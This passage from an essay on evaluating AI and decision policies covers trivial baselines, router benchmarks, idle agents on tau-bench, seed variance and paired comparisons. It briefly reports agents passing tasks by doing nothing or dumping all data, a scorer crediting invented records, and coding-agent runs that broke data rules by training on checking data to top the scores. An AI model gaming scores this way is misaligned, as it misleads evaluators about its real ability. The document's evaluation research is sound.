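| 5 | 720 | 660 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,400 | 800 |

With the earlier penalty of 5 units for a missed handover, policy B beats policy A and both constant policies. The trivial policy to beat is now always passing, which is right on only 20% of requests but loses less than always answering when the penalty is above 4 units. Compared with always passing, B reduces the loss by 17.5% and A by 10%.

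If a missed handover costs 7 units, the company would do better to pass every request to a human than to use either learned policy. B's advantage disappears when the cost is slightly more than 6 units. The tester can't work out that point from an accuracy of 82%, and so has to find the best constant action again whenever the costs change.

B might do better with a different cut-off. Many learned policies estimate a probability before they choose, and the company can change the cut-off they apply to it. If $p$ is the estimated chance that a request needs a human, answering has an expected cost of $5p$ and passing has one of $1-p$. Passing has the lower expected cost when $5p > 1-p$, that is, when $p$ is above one-sixth. A policy built with a cut-off of one-half would pass far too few requests to a human at these costs, so the company should test it again with a cut-off of one-sixth before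 rejecting it.

### Copying a common habit

Agreement with the log should also be compared with a majority baseline, which always chooses the most common recorded action. If human staff answered 90% of the requests in the log, a policy that always answers agrees with 90% of it. Even a policy that answers a random 90% of requests agrees with 82% of the log, because the policy and the staff both answer $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of requests and both pass on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$.

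An agreement of 88% therefore sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For a policy that also answers 90% of requests and agrees with the log 88% of the time, kappa is $0.06/0.18$, or about 0.33. A policy that always answers has a kappa of zero. Kappa removes the credit for matching a common action, but it doesn't measure whether the staff's decisions were good. If the staff answered so many requests because passing one on meant filling in a form, a policy that copied this habit would still get a high kappa.

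### Baselines for other kinds of decision

There are other ways to score well with little skill, and each calls for a different baseline.

| Baseline | What it does | What a good score for it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks any available action with equal probability | Guessing works, or the options are nearly equal |
| One constant action | Takes the same action every time, such as holding the car's speed and heading | The same action is right in most of the test cases |
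| Doing nothing | Ends the task at once | The test counts inaction as success |
| Most popular item | Shows everyone the same item | Information about the user adds little |
| Best single option | Sends every case to the option with the best average | Choosing case by case adds little |
| Existing system | Repeats what the current staff or software would do | There is little to gain from replacing it |
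| Imitation of the log | Predicts the recorded action and takes it | A learned policy's score may come from the skill of whoever produced the log |
| Nearest neighbours | Does what worked best in the most similar past cases | A more complex model adds little |

The popularity baseline can be hard to beat. In the Yahoo contest that Nicol and colleagues analysed, the winner ignored visitor characteristics. For a company deciding whether to deploy a policy, the most important baseline is the existing system, but public benchmarks often don't have one. For a forecast of how a language model will behave after release, the equivalent baseline is the prediction that nothing will change.

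### Routers against a single model

Language-model routing shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li and colleagues trained routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over datasets with equal weight for each dataset, regardless of size.

| | 20 small models | 13 flagship models |
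|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Perfect chooser | 91.6 | 85.7 |

Among the small models, the best router beats random choice by 23 points but beats the best single model, Qwen3-8B, by only four, which is 17% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the perfect chooser. Among the flagship models, the best router closes 13% of the gap between GPT-5 and the perfect chooser.

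RouterDC, one of the small-model routers, scores 61.3. That is more than 12 points above random choice, so it would seem to work well if random choice were the only baseline. But it is almost seven points below Qwen3-8B, so a company could get more correct answers by sending every query to Qwen3-8B.

Li and colleagues chose the best single model using the test results, which makes the baseline slightly too strong. This probably made no difference here, because Qwen3-8B led the next small model by almost three points and GPT-5 led the next flagship by five, so choosing on the training data would very likely have given the same two models. The best router also benefits from hindsight, since it is the winner among several.

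The baseline that uses the best model for each dataset beats every router in both pools. It relies on knowing which dataset a question came from and picks its models in hindsight, but it doesn't use the question itself. Li and colleagues infer that much of what routers gain may come from telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and code. Avengers, the best router in both pools, fits this account. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and sends each new question to the model that did best on its group. Its only neural network is an off-the-shelf model that turns questions into lists of numbers, yet on the small models it matched Model-SAT, a router with about 14 billion trainable parameters.

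OpenRouter's commercial router did worse than random choice, averaging 49.7 on the nine of ten flagship datasets it completed. On those nine, random choice among the 13 flagship models averaged 55.0 and GPT-5 averaged 65.6. Because the router has no score on the tenth dataset, its average isn't directly comparable with the other published averages. OpenRouter chose from its own, larger list of models, which included GPT-5 but also many cheaper and older ones, so the result reflects that list and the company's priorities as well as the quality of the routing.

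Routers are also meant to save money, so they should be compared with a random policy that costs the same. Three of the routers choose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B. Based on the published costs and scores, sending a random 44% of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would cost as much as the router FrugalGPT and score about 60.2, compared with FrugalGPT's 59.7. HybridLLM beat a random policy of equal cost by less than a point. RouteLLM beat its random baseline by three points, and it also scored higher than GPT-5 alone while costing 11% less.

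Lucky guesses inflate the perfect chooser's score, which makes it a less useful comparison than it looks. If 20 models guessed independently at a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the perfect chooser scores 97% while the best small model scores 59%. Some of that gap reflects real specialisation, but no router could predict which model was about to guess correctly.

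### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour router needs no training beyond storing the training questions and each model's scores on them. It turns each new question into a list of numbers, finds the $k$ stored questions whose lists are closest, and averages each model's scores on them. It then picks the model with the best average, after subtracting a cost penalty if cost matters.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared nearest neighbours with more elaborate routers on ten sets of models and questions. The score combines quality and cost across a range of budgets, with a maximum of 100. Random choice averaged 40.4 and a perfect router 64.9. With $k = 100$, nearest neighbours averaged 52.7, ahead of a standard neural network at 51.7, a graph network at 51.8 and an attention-based router at 50.2. The best method was a linear model, at 53.1, rather than the nearest neighbours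 named in the paper's subtitle. Both are simple baselines, so the results still support the paper's case against complex routers.

Simple baselines still need tuning. With $k = 10$, nearest neighbours averaged 49.2 but scored 39.7 on one set of models, below the 42.0 for random choice. Raising $k$ to 100 lifted the score on that set to 56.2. If a researcher tunes a new router carefully but runs nearest neighbours without tuning it, most of the router's lead may come from the difference in tuning.

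Li explains the good results by showing that similar questions tend to suit the same models. On two datasets, the further apart two questions were, the less the models' scores on them agreed, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. The method should do worse where this pattern doesn't hold. Li's examples are unusual questions with few close neighbours, tasks that combine several subjects, and models whose performance changes quickly.

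*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached much the same result in a larger comparison of 21 routers on five benchmarks. All the routers used the same data splits, and each router's settings were chosen on separate validation data. Nearest neighbours averaged 76.95% and the top router 77.01%. With 21 candidates, a lead that small could easily come from picking the winner after seeing the scores. The best routers were still 11 to 29 points below a perfect chooser, depending on the benchmark.

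### Agents that do nothing

For an AI agent, which carries out a task over several steps with tools, the natural baseline is to stop immediately. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer, with a language model playing the customer. The agent passes a task if the company's database ends up in the correct state. Some tasks also require the agent's replies to contain a specific piece of text.

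Some of the customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns an empty response passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passes 35%. Another agent, which outputs all the data it can reach so that its response includes any required text, passes 40%.

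These totals don't show that the GPT-4o agent lacked skill, since its 35% may have come from bookings and refunds that an idle agent can't complete. Separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that don't would show whether it did, just as balanced accuracy separates policy A from always answering. The tasks an idle agent passes also inflate higher scores. An agent that passes 70% of the airline tasks, including all the ones an idle agent passes, has solved only 52% of the rest.

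Repeating the test doesn't lower an idle agent's score. To measure reliability, τ-bench reports the share of tasks that an agent passes in all $k$ attempts. An idle agent behaves identically each time, so it scores 38% for any $k$, while an agent that passes some tasks only some of the time scores lower as $k$ grows.

Zhu and colleagues report that the idle agent passes 6.0% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) counts 5 free passes among the 115 tasks, or 4.3%. Both papers describe free passes as tasks that need no change to the database and no particular reply. The gap is about two tasks and may come from different versions of the task files or from how each group ran the idle agent, but neither paper explains it. By either figure, free passes are a small problem in the retail tasks but a large one in the airline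 tasks.

Running an idle agent takes almost no resources, yet few benchmark developers have done it. Nine of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined in detail included no results for any trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants. Its developers reported how well a search engine did.

### Driving without cameras

Trivial baselines have sometimes changed how a field tests its policies. For several years, researchers ranked driving planners by how closely their paths matched those recorded in nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on the car's own recent movement, including its speed, without camera images or laser scans. Its average distance from the recorded path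 was about 20% lower than that of planners that used such sensor data, but those planners had lower collision rates.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) traced the result to the recordings, where the car drives straight ahead nearly three-quarters of the time. Planners that received the car's speed relied on it heavily and made little use of their cameras. Both weaknesses in the support-request example are present here, because carrying on as before is the majority action and distance from the recorded path measures agreement with the log.

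NAVSIM (2024), a later benchmark that also uses recorded drives, leaves out scenes where a car does well by simply holding its speed and heading. On the remaining scenes, a planner that knows only the car's own motion does much worse than planners with cameras. The same kind of planner had done embarrassingly well on nuScenes, and it became a routine check on NAVSIM.

### Learning without rewards

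Offline reinforcement learning methods learn a policy for a sequence of decisions from a log of situations, actions and rewards. The rewards are supposed to show which logged actions were worth repeating. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in a range of standard benchmark logs with zero or another single constant in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. On many of these benchmarks, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained with the true rewards.

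When rewards don't differ, the method stays close to the behaviour in the log, which works well if an expert produced it. Shin and colleagues conclude that performance on many of these benchmarks depends mainly on the quality of the data, so a high score there is poor evidence that a method has learned what to aim for. They found that rewards mattered more when the log contained very varied behaviour or several different tasks, and they recommend testing on logs where training with a trivial reward clearly makes the policy worse.

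*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) went further and found that policies could perform well even when trained on the negatives of the true rewards. The paper attributes this to the way researchers usually collect the logs, combined with the caution built into offline methods, which steer policies away from actions the log doesn't cover. That caution is useful for a robot that must avoid untested behaviour, but it makes it harder to use the benchmark to compare rewards.

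### Treating no one

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and several groups have used hospital records to learn policies for treating it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) note in *Trajectory Inspection* that the evaluation methods used to justify these learned policies have also given a "zero-drug" policy a high estimated value relative to current practice.

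The likely cause is that doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients die more often even with treatment. This is the earlier example of the robust and frail patients with the doctor's habit reversed. Suppose the drug now goes to 90% of the frail patients and 10% of the robust ones, and raises everyone's chance of recovery by ten points. Then 70% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 60% if no one were. But if the charts don't record who is frail, importance weighting estimates the recovery rate at 54% for treating everyone and 76% for treating no one.

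Here the trivial policy serves as a check on the evaluation. Nobody proposes leaving sepsis untreated, so a high score for that policy is a reason to distrust the evaluation. If the same evaluation also ranks a learned policy above current practice, that result is also doubtful, because the same bias could have produced it. The sensitivity analysis described earlier can show how strong the hidden factor would have to be to explain the result.

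To look for further problems, Ji and colleagues rebuilt a policy that Komorowski and colleagues had published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, using records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They compared the policy's individual recommendations with the doctors' decisions. For one group of fairly stable patients, which appeared 632 times in the training data, doctors most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressors. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a substantial dose of vasopressors. Doctors had chosen that treatment only six times, so its estimated benefit was based on those six decisions.

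### Reading a win or a loss

If a policy reliably beats every constant action, its choices must depend on the context in a way that helps, but the win doesn't show which part of the context it uses. A driving planner that ignores its cameras can still beat a policy of holding speed and heading, and only a comparison with a planner that has no camera input would expose this. Beating a trivial policy also doesn't show whether the learned policy would improve on the system already in place. Policy A beats always answering, but it could still do worse than the company's staff if they are right 90% of the time.

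Failing to beat a trivial baseline is harder to interpret, because sometimes the policy has learned a lot that the test can't detect. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in their own benchmark, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable source and clean them up. Two leading language models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8.

The evaluation had two faults. The software around the language model did the difficult parts itself, such as retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates, so every model produced the same results. The scorer checked the format of the results and the agent's own account of them, but did not compare the records with the correct ones. It gave an invented set of records 0.987 out of 1, the same score it gave the correct set.

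Zhang and colleagues then left the difficult parts to the models and scored the records against the truth. Eight models that had been almost impossible to tell apart now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Both changes were necessary, as a test of seven models on one task showed. When only the scoring was improved, all the models still got the same score. When the models did the difficult parts but the old scoring was kept, a model whose submissions were all wrong got credit.

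A simple way to check a scorer is to run it on work of known quality. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful τ-bench conversation, the scorer gave it full marks, and when they corrupted a single database entry, it gave zero. The scorer evidently distinguishes correct from incorrect work, so the idle agent passes because of the choice of tasks, and the remedy is to change or separate the tasks.

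Poor measurement doesn't seem to explain why routers do no better than nearest neighbours. Lu and colleagues suspected that chance was distorting the labels, since a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. They sampled ten answers per question and used the majority verdict, but about 93% of the gap between the best router and the perfect chooser remained. They then increased the training data from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used larger models to represent the questions and trained the routers more thoroughly. Together, the changes added an average of 1.24 points across eight routers.

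They attribute this to routers mostly learning which models are good in general. That can fail on questions that only a few models can answer, because the strongest model overall may not be one of them. On Lu and colleagues' benchmark, routers trailed the perfect chooser by 66 points on such questions and by 7 on the others. A question's wording may not contain enough information to predict which model will answer it correctly, in which case a better router would have the same limit. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router the beginning of each model's attempt before it chooses.

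## How many repeated runs are needed, and what should vary between them?

A policy that beats its baselines by two points in one run might score below them in the next. Repeated runs show how reliable the lead is, but only against the factors that varied between runs. If a company trains a support policy once and scores it ten times on the same 1,000 requests, the ten scores don't show how the policy would have scored if it had been trained a second time.

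| What changes between runs | What the average then describes |
|---|---|
| The recorded cases | Cases of this kind, rather than these particular ones |
| The split and order of the training data | Training on data like these, rather than on one split |
| The training seed | The training method, rather than one trained policy |
| Chance events in the environment, such as wind or traffic | How the policy usually fares there, rather than in one sequence of events |
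| The policy's own random choices at test time | Its average behaviour, rather than one set of answers |

What should vary between runs depends on the decision the results will inform. A company about to deploy one trained policy should spend its money on more test requests, because it doesn't need to know how policies trained with other seeds would have done. A company that retrains every month needs several seeds, and so does a researcher who recommends a training method, because other people will use it to train their own policies.

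Many programs generate all their random numbers from one global seed. Changing that seed between runs shows how much the results vary in total, but not which sources of randomness cause the variation. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the sources one at a time, which requires holding the others fixed.

### A formula for the spread

Suppose a tester trains a policy with $S$ different seeds and has each trained policy answer each of $N$ cases $K$ times. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is

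$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{N S K}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{case}}$ measures how much the chance of a right decision varies between cases, $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ how much overall accuracy varies between policies trained with different seeds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ how much repeated answers to the same case vary. A fuller formula has a fourth term for variation in which cases each seed does well on, and this term shrinks as $N \times S$ grows. Chance events in the environment count towards $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ if they occur independently for each case. An event that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, acts more like a difference between seeds.

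Suppose a policy has an accuracy of 84%. Its right-or-wrong scores have a variance of $0.84 \times 0.16$, or about 0.134. Suppose 0.09 of this comes from differences between cases and 0.044 from differences between repeated answers to the same case. Suppose also that accuracy varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Cases | Training seeds | Answers per case and seed | Standard error (points) |
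|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.58 |

Sampling ten answers per case barely reduces the standard error, because they all come from one training run. Using ten seeds reduces it much more, but going from ten seeds to 100 gains almost nothing. The first term contains neither $S$ nor $K$, so with 1,000 cases the standard error can't fall below 0.95 points, however many runs are used. The coin-flipping learner described earlier is the opposite extreme, because only separate runs help there.

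### How many runs a difference requires

Suppose two agents get $n$ independent runs each, and the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time. So

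$$\Delta \ge (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. If $\sigma^2$ is replaced by the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, the rule gives almost exactly the 356 robot trials that Gao and colleagues calculated for distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

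Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, applied this rule to coding agents. They tested three language models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two settings for randomness. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. Identical runs had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The number of runs needed per agent follows from the rule:

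| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries are too low because the rule assumes that $\sigma$ is known, and one run is not enough to estimate it. Even at nine runs, estimating $\sigma$ from the same data raises the requirement to about ten. The table still shows that a single run establishes little. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, so a new agent that leads by two or three points after one run may be no better than the old one.

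### Why fixing the randomness doesn't work

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting a language model's temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between runs in any of their six comparisons, so it may not save money on repeated runs. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at 0 it should always pick the likeliest one. But rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and an agent's later steps build on them.

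In one case, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then, in one run, the model wrote that it would search for a particular class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Lowering the temperature can also change the policy under test. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A tester who chose temperature 0 to get steadier scores would have measured a much worse agent than the one people use, without making the scores any steadier.

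### More runs on the same tasks

All of these runs used the same 500 problems, so even 36 runs per agent can show only that one agent solves more of those problems than the other. The result might differ on a different set of 500.

The variance formula can roughly estimate the variation that repeated runs on the same problems miss, which comes from the choice of problems. With its other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run had used 500 fresh problems, the standard deviation would have been $\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656/500}$, or 2.1 points. Variances add, so the choice of problems must contribute $\sqrt{2.1^2 - 1.5^2}$, also about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs on the same problems reduces the variation between runs to 0.5 points but leaves the variation from the choice of problems at 1.5.

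Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of two models whose answers never change between runs. Model A is right on a random 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and model B on a random 52. Repeated runs therefore have a spread of zero, but nobody should conclude that B is better. Wang allows that repeated runs are enough when the test questions are the only ones that matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

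### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Whether to add more questions or more answers per question depends on which source of uncertainty is larger. Wang measured both sources using results for more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that variation between repeated answers usually contributed more than the choice of questions.

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of the standard error from the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers. Averaging 36 answers per question there would make the two standard errors roughly equal and cut the total to just under a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

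DeepSWE-preview's two sources were about equal because that calculation was for a single agent's score. When two models answer the same questions, the same ones tend to be hard for both, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty.

Wang's finding has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the answers contributed more of the variation at a temperature of 0.8 and the questions contributed more at 0.2, though the total was similar. All the data also came from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, so a tester using a different kind of score should measure both sources before deciding whether to collect more answers or more questions.

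The crude way to measure the noise from answers is to run the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the totals. Wang shows that calculating how much the answers to each question vary, and then combining the results, is far more precise. In a simulation with five runs of 100 questions, the variance of the crude estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate, because it relies on only five totals rather than on estimates from 100 questions.

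This shortcut doesn't work for training seeds, because changing the seed can raise or lower a model's score on many questions at once. Estimating the seed term requires training several times with different seeds and comparing the total scores.

### One task and hundreds of runs

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used the opposite design, with one task and hundreds of runs. A coding agent had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the finished program's AUC (the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one) on a million flights that the agents never saw.

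One study ran six pairings of an agent with a language model 52 times each in its main experiment. Among runs that followed the rules, the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart on average, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs. If a tester compared two agents on the same language model using three runs of each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

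By the sample-size rule, telling the agents apart would take about 39 runs of each on one model and about 113 on another. Those figures are for the widest gap between agents on each model, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked after seeing the results, so most comparisons would need more runs. Switching to a bigger model had a larger effect, which was easier to detect. It raised the score by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors from zero after roughly 150 runs of each model. A single run of each would still have favored the smaller model 28% of the time.

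With a million test flights, the choice of flights added a standard error of only about 0.0005. But this accounts only for variation among flights from 2006, the same year as the data the agents used to check their progress. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from 2007, the average gain over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of 446 programs did worse than the original. More runs or more flights from 2006 would not have revealed this.

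### What reinforcement learning found out about seeds

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and applied a t-test, which compares the difference between the groups' averages with the spread within each group. The difference was statistically significant ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$), even though both groups used the same algorithm. At the time, some papers averaged fewer than five runs, and some selected the best few from a larger number.

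The example shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often, because it used only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also got a false alarm, with $p = 0.031$ for two groups of five runs of the same algorithm. They then estimated how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, the more reliable of their two tests raised a false alarm a little more often than the intended 5% of the time.

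Missing a real difference seems to be the bigger danger with so few seeds. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm over five seeds. The variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, and the p-value was 0.1. They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the p-value was 0.0037.

They also warn against planning a study from a small pilot. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, but an underestimate of 40% is not unusual. With an error that large, a comparison that really needs 17 seeds appears to need only seven. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then using more runs than the calculated number.

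Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, checked published results for algorithms that play Atari video games. Papers usually reported the median score across games, based on five to 20 runs. The researchers collected 100 runs of each algorithm and repeatedly drew samples from them as small as the published ones. Published medians were far too high or too low, and the median was still quite uncertain with 50 runs.

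Reinforcement-learning researchers now commonly recommend reporting results with intervals. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) calls documenting seeds and releasing code essential to the field's progress. But most papers that test AI agents still run each task only once, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. The developers of MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, ask for at least three seeds. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of about 3.4 points.

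### Which summary to report

The mean suits readers who care about average performance, but it should be reported with the number of runs, what varied between them, and a measure of spread. That measure should be named, because some researchers put a standard deviation after "±" and others a standard error. Henderson and colleagues report 5,579 ± 354 for one set-up, where 354 is the standard error over five runs. The standard deviation is therefore about 790, which is the figure that matters to someone who will train the policy once.

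A few extreme runs can move the mean a lot. Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In their data, its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's. But it can hide failures. Suppose 16 of 20 training runs score 80 and the other four learn nothing and score 0. The mean is 64, but the interquartile mean is 80 because it discards all four failures.

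For some users, the failures matter most. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on logs from a simulated industrial plant. An operator who has only a log can't easily tell which policy is good, and so has to stop training at some arbitrary point and deploy the result. They therefore took the scores from the last tenth of training in each of five runs, pooled them, and reported the tenth percentile, the level that 90% of the scores exceed. In the example with 20 runs, the tenth percentile is 0. It is a noisy figure when there are few seeds, because it may depend on a single bad run. (Scores from the same training run are also not independent, which matters when choosing a significance test.)

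### The best of several runs

The best score from several runs overestimates average performance, and the overestimate grows with the number of runs. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three will be about 1.3 points above the average and the best of ten about 2.3 points above it. A team's best run out of ten would therefore appear to beat another team's single run of an identical agent.

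The best of several attempts is the right measure if the deployed system will also make several attempts and can recognise a success. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with one scaffold, solving 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. The 15.5% is the relevant figure for a user who needs the agent to work every time. If every problem had been equally hard, the agent would have solved about 88% at least once and under 1% every time. Much of the average therefore comes from problems that it nearly always solves.

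The two quantities can rank policies differently. Wang imagines a model A that has a 10% chance of solving any problem, and a model B that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can check the answers and there is time for many attempts, A will eventually solve every problem, while B will still solve only half.

Choosing the highest score can also select a run that broke the rules. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for example by training on the labelled flights meant for checking progress. Those ten included the seven highest scores. After rejecting such runs, the researchers kept whichever of three attempts scored best on the checking data. This raised the median AUC on the hidden 2006 flights by 0.0081 over a single attempt, but three attempts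 were far too few to show which agent was better.

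## What is gained by pairing the runs?

Pairing can make a comparison more precise without extra runs. In a paired design, both policies train on the same split of the data and face the same test cases in the same order, with the same random events in the environment. The tester subtracts one score from the other within each pair and analyses the differences. If one pair contains many hard cases, both scores drop and the difference hardly changes.

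### The variance of a difference

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two scores in a pair, with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ over all possible pairs. Expanding the square gives the variance of the difference:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big] = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is the average of $(A-\mu_A)(B-\mu_B)$. It is positive when the two policies tend to do better than usual on the same pairs, and zero when their runs are independent.

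If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the covariance is $r\sigma^2$. The average difference over $n$ pairs then has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}$$

With $n$ independent runs of each policy, the variance of the difference in mean scores is $2\sigma^2/n$. Pairing multiplies this variance, and therefore the number of runs needed, by $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between paired scores. With $r = 0.9$, a comparison that would take 40 independent runs of each policy takes four pairs, plus perhaps two more because four pairs give a poor estimate of the spread. With $r = 0.5$, it takes 20 pairs.

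Policies A and B handled the same 1,000 support requests, so their results are already paired. Their right-or-wrong scores have variances of 0.134 and 0.148. Both policies are right on 79% of requests, so the covariance is $0.79 - 0.84 \times 0.82$, or about 0.101, and the correlation is 0.72. The standard error of the two-point gap is 1.7 points if the scores are treated as independent, but 0.9 points if they are paired. To detect a two-point gap 80% of the time, the company would need about 1,560 shared requests, compared with 5,500 separate requests for each policy.

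### Common random numbers

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, credits it to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from the variance formula above and ask when the covariance is sure to be positive.

The gain from pairing depends on whether both systems respond in the same direction when a random input changes, and whether small changes in the input produce small changes in the result. Two versions of a checkout queue, one with a faster cashier, meet both conditions. A burst of customers lengthens the wait in each, so much of the burst's effect cancels when the tester subtracts one wait from the other.

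Glasserman and Yao prove that the technique works for a class of systems that includes this queue. Their proof assumes limits on what can happen when events change order, and they advise anyone with a different system to check those limits first. The proof does not cover a queue that serves several types of customer, because swapping two arrivals can change what happens next. There is no such guarantee for learned policies either, so the tester has to measure the correlation.

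### Twenty-two seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing runs by seed in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which 100 households and a government all learn by trial and error. Sharma trained the government with and without the power to pay a universal basic income. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds, giving 44 runs under each of three objectives. The table gives the correlation between the two versions across seeds.

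| Government's objective | Correlation for GDP | Correlation for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Raise GDP and reduce inequality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

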